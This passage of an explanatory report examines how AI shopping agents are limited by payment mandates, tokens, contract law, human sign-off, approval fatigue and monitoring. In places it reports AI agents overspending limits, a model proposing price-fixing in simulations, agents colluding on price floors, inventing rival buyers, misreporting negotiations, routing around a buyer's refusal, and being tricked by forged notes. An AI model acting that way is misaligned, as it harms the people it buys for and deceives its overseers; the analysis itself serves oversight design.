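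Even the units of a spending limit can cause errors. AP2 defines the ceiling on a single payment in cents, so $70 is written as 7000, but its example of a total budget is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A program that entered 7000 for both limits, meaning $70, could give an agent a total budget of $7,000.

AP2 also does not hide the limit from the model, because the agent drafts the mandate. It mostly hides the limit from the seller, since the limit is in the payment mandate. But a seller may act as its own payment processor, and could then probably read the limit, reject the order and ask for $69.

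These details may change. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 to its work on common standards, which also received a Mastercard scheme called Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines what a user consented to and Verifiable Intent provides the evidence of that consent.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

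OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched a rival scheme in 2025, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which limits an agent's authority with a single-use token. According to the protocol's *Delegate payment*, a request for a token contains the card details and an allowance, which states the maximum amount, currency, seller, checkout session and expiry time.

For the desk, the agent would agree on a price of $50 and open a checkout session with the seller. Once the buyer approved the purchase, the seller's payment provider would issue a token for up to $50, valid only for that seller and session until, say, that evening. A $60 charge would fail, and a thief could not spend the token with another seller.

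| | AP2, buyer absent | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the agent shops | Buyer signs open mandates with conditions | None in the payment request |
| Approval of the specific basket | Agent signs closed mandates tied to the seller's signed basket | Buyer approves the purchase, and a one-time token covers it |
| What the seller can verify | The agent's authority to buy these items | That the token works for this checkout |
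| What the payment side can verify | Signatures, amount, payee, dates | Amount, seller, session, expiry |

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the token as unusable outside the limits of the purchase the user approved, and leaves refunds and disputed charges to the merchant. These limits protect the buyer after the purchase is settled, but they don't restrain the agent while it haggles, because the token has no field for the buyer's $70 limit. If a program copied the basket's total into the allowance, a $75 basket would get a $75 allowance. The protocol therefore relies on the buyer checking the basket, or on other software that knows the buyer's limit.

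Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* reports that OpenAI narrowed its use of the protocol to product discovery in March 2026.

### What a valid mandate cannot prove

In AP2's worked example, a buyer authorises up to $200 for a pair of limited-edition trainers and the agent pays $199. Every check passes, and would still pass if another shop sold the same pair for $150. In the desk sale, a seller who had learned the buyer's limit and held out for $68 would have a complete set of valid signatures.

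The seller's signature shows that the seller offered this desk at this price, but not that the drawers work. The buyer's signature shows that the buyer approved the text on the screen. The agent wrote that text, so if it misunderstood what the buyer wanted, the buyer may sign without noticing the mistake. The mandates also don't record how the agents reached the price, so they wouldn't reveal that an agent had invented a rival buyer or that the sellers had agreed on a price floor among themselves.

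A mandate does limit the damage a manipulated agent can cause. AP2's documentation says such an agent may choose badly and claims only that the mandate's conditions limit the worst case. If the desk turns out to be useless, the buyer loses at most $70.

The mandates and receipts also provide evidence in a dispute. They show what the buyer approved and what each company saw, although AP2 leaves the rules for deciding the dispute to others. This evidence can work against the buyer, for example if they complain about paying $68 after signing an authorisation for $70.

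### When an agent goes beyond its instructions

Anthropic said in April 2026 that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", according to NDTV Profit, but existing law does answer some basic questions.

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted in some form. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. The desk sale at $50 is therefore a contract, although neither principal read the messages. Ordinary law determines the contract's terms, and section 14 does not cover an agent that ignored its instructions.

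The official comments on the act treat an electronic agent as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the results. On that view, the buyer owes $75 even though the prompt set a limit of $70. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts to adapt. The act lets a person escape only some of their own errors in dealing with the other side's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 desks instead of 10 on a site with no way to correct the number. That rule doesn't fit a model that overspends for its own principal.

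When a human agent exceeds a private limit, the doctrine of apparent authority usually determines whether the deal is binding. If a company sends an employee to buy furniture and privately tells them to spend no more than $70, a seller who doesn't know about the limit can generally hold the company to a $75 deal. The seller must reasonably believe that the employee has authority, and that belief must come from something the company said or did. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not as legal agents, so courts could apply the doctrine to AI only by analogy.

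French law makes a similar distinction. Under article 1984 of the Civil Code, one person gives another a mandate to act in their name (Loupia, 2026, *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles*). An AI agent is not a person, so a "mandate" in a payment protocol is not a mandate in that sense.

The tool view and apparent authority lead to the same result when the limit is secret. They can differ when the seller knows the limit, because a seller who has seen a $70 ceiling cannot reasonably believe that the agent may agree to $75. Showing the ceiling protects the buyer if the agent exceeds it, but it also lets the seller know how much to ask for. A buyer could avoid this by stating at the start that no deal binds until the payment company has accepted a valid mandate. The seller would then know that the agent's authority was limited, but not the figure. It is untested whether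 a court would give effect to such a notice if only software had read it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, even if the outcome was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. A seller offered $75 for a desk has no reason to suspect an error, so the buyer would have to pay. A seller offered $750 for the same desk should suspect one, and a seller who hid an instruction to the buyer's agent in the listing would know that the buyer didn't expect the result.

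The closest court decision, by Singapore's Court of Appeal in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), predates language models. The case concerned cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The exchange had cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. The court asked what the programmer knew when writing the program, found that the programmer had not known the other side would be acting under a mistake, and upheld the trades. The court assumed that the programs did exactly what their authors specified, so its reasoning is harder to apply to a model when neither its maker nor its user predicted what it would agree to.

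Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim of harm by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The statute doesn't determine when a contract exists, and no court seems to have ruled in 2026 on whether a principal must honour a deal between two language-model agents when its own agent broke a limit. Whether the buyer can recover the extra $5 from the company that supplied the agent is a separate question from whether the buyer has to pay the seller.

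### The signed statement Anthropic has explored

The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026) used unnamed sources to report on Anthropic's plans. According to Realtid, one person close to the company told the newspaper that Anthropic had explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Realtid compares to a power of attorney. Anthropic declined to comment, so the idea rests on a single anonymous account and may never become a product.

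According to NDTV Profit, the document would record the user's objectives as well as instructions and rules, so it would cover more than a payment limit does. A desk buyer could state in it that drawers matter more than a low price. No card network can check in code whether the agent followed that preference, but a person settling a complaint could compare the preference with the purchase.

It is unclear who else would read the document. If it went to the seller's agent, it could show that the buyer's agent had authority. The same source said that Anthropic was weighing how suspicious its agents should be of others without becoming "paranoid". A signature from the other side's principal would give those agents something to check. But a full statement of objectives would also reveal to the seller how badly the buyer wants the desk, so the user would probably need a short version for the other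 side and a complete one to keep.

A signed statement would still depend on the agent understanding it. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers compared AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass a licensing exam. They suggested that AI agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they understand their clients. Such a test might show the agent and the buyer the same few listings before the search for a desk begins, then compare their choices.

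## When to cap the stakes and when to ask a person

A principal who can sign a limit and have software enforce it still has to choose the figure. The desk buyer set $70 because a nearby shop sold an equally good desk at that price, but an agent that shops all year needs more than one number. There are five main kinds of limit:

- A cap per deal limits the value of any single purchase or sale.
- A cap on total exposure limits what the agent may commit across all its deals in a day, a month or a project.
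- Sign-off above a threshold lets the agent close small deals alone and sends larger ones to a person.
- Sign-off for unusual terms sends a deal to a person at any price if, say, the seller is new or the contract renews automatically.
- A limit on irreversible deals stops the agent from committing to anything the principal can't cancel or return, or requires sign-off first.

A per-deal cap is the easiest to set, but it isn't enough on its own because it doesn't limit the number of deals. With a $20 cap, an agent that makes 100 purchases a day can spend $2,000 a day. A seller can also get around the cap by splitting the bill. If the desk seller takes $66 for the desk and $9 for delivery as two payments, each is under a $70 cap, but the buyer pays $75. A $70 cap on everything the agent spends on the desk would block the second payment.

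Refusals have a similar gap. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what coding assistants may do, raises the question of what it means to deny an action when the agent can find another way. A buyer might turn down a desk because it is ugly, and the agent might then buy the same model from another seller.

Most principals will want a combination of limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first refuses anything on a forbidden list, then allows low-risk actions, and sends whatever is left to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether that damage could be undone. A shopping agent built this way might reorder printer paper without asking, check with its owner before paying a stranger for a desk, and never buy gift cards.

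### When a review is worth its cost

A review before a deal binds saves money only if the deal is bad and the reviewer notices. A principal should therefore ask for sign-off when

*q* × *b* × *L* > *R*

where *q* is the share of bad deals the reviewer catches, *b* is the chance that a deal is bad, *L* is the loss from a bad deal and *R* is the cost of a review.

In this invented example, a reviewer catches 50% of bad deals, 2% of deals are bad, and a bad deal loses half the price. A review takes six minutes, which costs $3 for someone who values an hour at $30. At a price *P*, the review saves an average of 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5*P*, or 0.005*P*, which exceeds $3 when the price is above $600. If the reviewer catches only 10% of bad deals, the average saving falls to 0.001*P* and the threshold rises to $3,000. For a desk priced below $600, neither review is worth the time.

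The other inputs matter as much as the catch rate. If 20% of deals with unusual terms are bad, the careful reviewer's threshold for those deals is $60, which is a reason to flag them at any price. If the buyer can return an item for $15 in postage, a review saves an average of 15 cents whatever the item costs, so even a $2,000 sofa doesn't need one. If a non-refundable flight is worthless when the date is wrong, the whole price is at risk and the threshold drops to $300. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues for making reversibility part of the permission decision, and these examples support that.

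A ten-second review costs about eight cents at the same hourly rate. If it catches 10% of bad deals, it pays for itself above $83, and the six-minute review is better only above about $730. Interrupting the person probably costs more than the ten seconds of their time, so the real thresholds would be higher.

The rule leaves out good deals that the reviewer turns down. If the reviewer turns down 1% of good deals, and a good deal is worth 10% of its price to the buyer, these mistakes cost about 0.001*P*. The careful reviewer's threshold then rises from $600 to about $750. For the reviewer who catches only 10%, the mistakes cancel nearly all of the benefit, and the threshold is about $150,000.

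The formula also assumes that each dollar lost hurts equally, however large the total loss. An agent acting for a household that would struggle to replace $3,000 should ask sooner than the formula suggests, while a large company's agent can follow it more closely.

### Approval fatigue

The catch rate is the hardest input to estimate, and it seems to fall as people get more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents have been asking for permission the longest.

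Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In each session, Anthropic replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With the other invented figures unchanged, the threshold for a purchase would be about $1,800 at the 17% rate and about $6,000 at the 5% rate.

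An automated check, in which a second model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. A principal who already has such a check should count only what a person would catch beyond it. If the same results held for purchases, adding a $3 human review would be worth its cost only for those above about $53,000.

The study's results may not hold for purchases. Anthropic published it to explain why it was making the automated check its default, and the testers had no code of their own at stake. A shell command is also harder to read than a price. Someone about to spend $600 of their own money would probably look harder, so the study is better evidence that attention declines than of how low it starts. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the automated check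 still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run something, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. But a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 2% of deals are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task, though some may have changed their minds about what they wanted. People still seem to engage more with an occasional question about the whole job than with many small ones, which suggests asking the desk buyer once, about a shortlist, instead of at every counter-offer.

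In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people reviewing code written by AI agents approved a larger share of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper considers habit the better explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But it can't rule out that they had learned the agents were reliable.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31 cases, some of which overlap with the 80, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A purchase request that reads "Approve order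 8841?" would be similarly uninformative. The request should show the item, the total with delivery, the other quotes and whether the buyer can return it.

Asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a program that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that a malicious action late in the longer stream will get through. Suppose a company's agents make 500 deals a day, ten of them bad. A tired reviewer who looks at all 500 and catches 10% of the bad ones stops one. If software picks out 50 suspicious deals, including six of the bad ones, a fresher reviewer who catches half of those six stops three.

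A company can measure how often its reviewers catch bad proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong but harmless proposals among the real ones and blocking them even if a reviewer approves. It also suggests tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and warns that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy claims. A household could not measure its catch rate alone because it would have too few planted deals. If someone caught one out of ten, their true catch rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. A company that supplies agents could pool results from thousands of users.

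### What a reviewer can see

Even an attentive reviewer can catch only mistakes that show on the screen. The failures of buying agents differ a great deal in this respect:

| Failure | What the buyer sees before approving | Would a person catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | A second identical snowboard | Usually |
| Price over the limit | A total above the limit | Often, but code is more reliable |
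| First offer accepted too soon | One reasonable price | Only with other quotes beside it |
| Weaker model overpaid | A price a little high | Rarely |
| Seller learned the limit | A price within the limit | Rarely |
| Sellers kept prices up together | Several similar quotes | Almost never |
| Agent misreported the talks | The agent's own account | Only if the seller's signed offer is on the screen |

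Human approval works best for catching the wrong item, because the user knows things the agent doesn't. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Opus beat Haiku in Project Swap on a score based on a ranking of books that Claude had worked out. A stronger model could therefore score well by winning a book its user didn't want, which the user could easily have refused if asked.

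Overpaying is much harder to spot. Project Deal's participants rated deals by the weaker and stronger models as almost equally fair, despite the gap in prices. Anthropic said it does not think agents should be deployed to trade without sign-off. With sign-off, the owner of the duplicate snowboard would surely have said no, but most of the deals at worse prices would probably still have gone through.

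Showing the buyer other quotes helps with only some of these failures. A buyer who sees offers of $68, $55 and $52 for similar desks will ask why the agent chose the $68 one. But if three sellers' agents have all held out for $68, the buyer will take the matching quotes as reassurance that $68 is the market price.

### Objections to sign-off

Having a person approve deals can cost more than the agent saves. Many of the expected gains come from deals too small to justify a person's time, and each review uses some of that time. If each party had spent $3 reviewing each of the 186 deals in Project Deal's real run, the reviews would have cost $1,116, more than a quarter of the value of the goods. On the invented figures, they would have prevented about $40 of losses. Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend on how users weigh decision quality against saved effort, and a person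 who reviews every deal still does much of the work.

Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. According to PYMNTS, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate supplier deals that are too numerous for any human team. Companies can still have people review some deals. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before Anthropic released its automated check. The prototype approved routine coding actions 90% of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person. A procurement team could likewise have a person review contracts that are large, unusual or hard to leave.

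Reviews also take time, and the seller's agent may accept another offer while the desk buyer is in a meeting. This matters most for scarce goods, where a principal might do better to approve a shortlist and a price in advance.

Another objection is that a limit can leak. A seller who knows that the buyer reviews any price above $60 can ask for $59. This does less harm than leaking the $70 limit, because the buyer pays $11 less, but it gives sellers a price to aim for. Disclosing the threshold can also help the buyer. An agent that can honestly say "I can accept $50 now, but I have to ask about anything more" gives the seller a reason to take $50, much as a car salesman does by saying he has to check with his manager. The buyer could make reviews harder for sellers to predict by having the software also send a few smaller deals for review at random.

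A single threshold also doesn't vary with the counterpart. The same $100 limit applies to a neighbour selling a lamp and to a retailer whose model may be much stronger than the buyer's. Lowering the threshold for strong counterparts would lead to more human reviews, but the reviewer would still have trouble spotting an overpayment. A weak agent would probably gain more from competing quotes or a posted price.

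### Benchmarks, cancellation and insurance

No published study seems to have tested the main alternatives to human sign-off in a market of agents, so the case for each rests on how it works in other settings.

A price benchmark compares a deal with recent sales of similar items. Software could block, or send for review, any price more than 20% above the average. This rule would miss the 12% that buyers with the weaker model overpaid in Project Deal. A 10% limit would catch it but would also stop many ordinary deals. Benchmarks are better at detecting small overpayments when they are applied to the average of many purchases. Suppose prices for comparable items have a standard deviation of 20%. A 12% overpayment on one purchase could easily be chance. Over 25 purchases, the standard deviation of the average is 20/√25, or 4%, so an average overpayment of 12% is unlikely to be chance. A company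 could run this check every month, and a household perhaps once a year. Many used goods have no benchmark, and where one exists, the check would reveal little if sellers had kept prices up together, because the benchmark would include the inflated prices.

A cancellation period moves the review to after the deal. That can help the buyer catch more problems, because they can inspect the desk itself and pull out the drawers. Consumers in the European Union already have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases from businesses. This right would not protect the desk buyer, because it doesn't cover purchases from private sellers. It also excludes hotel rooms and catering booked for a particular date. The American cooling-off rule gives buyers three days to cancel some sales made at their homes, but it excludes sales made entirely online.

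Longer cancellation periods would burden sellers. The desk seller may have turned away another buyer, and sellers would be unsure of every sale in a market where agents cancel freely. A short period, such as an hour during which either side can withdraw, would catch duplicate snowboards with little burden on sellers, but only if a person looked within the hour. People can tire of checking afterwards too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described giving up on reviewing what their agents had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

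Insurance would spread the remaining losses. On the invented figures, the expected loss is 1% of the price, or 50 cents on a $50 desk, so a policy could cost far less than a $3 review. But while an insurer can easily check whether the wrong item arrived, it would struggle to check whether the price should have been lower. Insured buyers might also be less careful with their instructions. Losses might come all at once, because a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy. An insurer worried about that would presumably require its own caps.

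National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?* summarises law professor Mark Bartholomew's proposed rules for companies that supply agents. They include independent audits, labels that disclose how an agent's algorithm works, protection against self-dealing and an off switch. An agent's maker would be self-dealing if it earned a commission from one of the sellers. A reviewer can't see that commission on an approval screen, so an audit is the better way to catch it. An off switch helps only if someone uses it in time, and an agent with a $2,000 daily cap could spend the full amount before its owner looked in the evening.

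### Brokers' duties and exams for agents

Human brokers also make binding deals for clients who can't judge every price. They owe their clients certain duties, and many must pass an exam before they can practise. Regulators could set similar duties for AI agents and certify the ones that pass a test.

A stockbroker must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a client's order. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, lists factors for judging this, including how many markets the broker checked. A similar duty would suit buying agents. An agent that took the first offer from the first seller to reply would breach this duty, whatever the price. Regulators could check compliance from the agent's records, without having to decide what the item was worth.

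The duty is easier to enforce for shares than for used furniture, because quoted share prices show what a client could have paid at the time. An auditor of a furniture purchase could count the quotes but not easily tell whether they were good.

Exams are a weaker safeguard, even for people. DeSantis (2026) complains in *The Real Estate Industry Doesn't Need More Agents. It Needs Better Ones* that in some parts of the United States, a person can get a property licence within weeks and start handling sales worth millions of dollars. He wants new estate agents to work under supervision before they represent clients alone. An AI agent could start in a similar way, with a person signing off on every deal at first and higher caps as its record grows. But approval rates from the early period would be poor evidence of reliability if the person had stopped reading the deals before approving them.

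An examiner can test an AI agent more thoroughly than a person by running it through thousands of negotiations in an afternoon, including hostile ones, and changing the questions each time. But a developer can replace the model overnight, and a newer version can behave worse, as Claude Fable 5 did when it proposed price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulations. A certificate should therefore apply to one version and lapse when the model changes.

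The client would also have to know that the certified model was doing the bargaining. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing FlashProve, a cryptographic system that lets a provider prove which model produced a response. It would stop a service from certifying a strong model and quietly running a cheaper one.

### Whether limits should tighten when the other side is an agent

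People manipulate agents too. Anthropic reports that in its Project Vend, where a Claude model ran a small shop, employees goaded the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A later version of the shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did worse. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts that journalists twice persuaded the agent to cut all its prices to zero, once by appealing to its "communist roots" and once with forged notes from a board meeting. The shop ended more than $1,000 in the red. In both cases, it would have been a mistake to loosen the agent's limits because it was dealing with a person.

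A rule that depends on whether the counterpart is a person or an agent would also be hard to apply. A person can paste in messages that a model wrote, and an agent can use a human name, as the rivals in Andon Labs' vending market did. If agents faced tighter limits than people, their owners would have a reason to pass them off as people.

A tool such as FlashProve could in principle let a buyer set limits based on how strong the seller's model is. But a seller with a strong model gains nothing by proving it, and a seller could send messages from a weak model while a strong one planned its strategy. An honest seller could prove that its model was weak, but it would then be telling every buyer that its agent was easy to beat.

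Dealing with other agents does make large losses in a single day more likely. A person has to trick agents one conversation at a time, while a hostile agent can try thousands of approaches and repeat the one that works. The agent in the earlier example makes 100 purchases of $20 a day and loses half the price on a bad deal. If 2% of deals go wrong independently, it loses about $20 on a typical day. If instead a trick works on every purchase on 2% of days and everything goes right on the rest, the average loss is the same, but a bad day costs $1,000. Requiring sign-off above a threshold doesn't help, because each purchase is only $20. A total cap of $200 a day would limit the loss to $100.

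Dealing with another agent is a good reason to tighten limits on the number of deals, total spending, and spending with any one seller, but a weaker reason to ask a person about each deal. These limits can work without identifying the other party as an agent, because unusual speed and repetition show up in payment records. A buying agent could also copy a similar rule from Claude Code, which goes back to asking the user if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.
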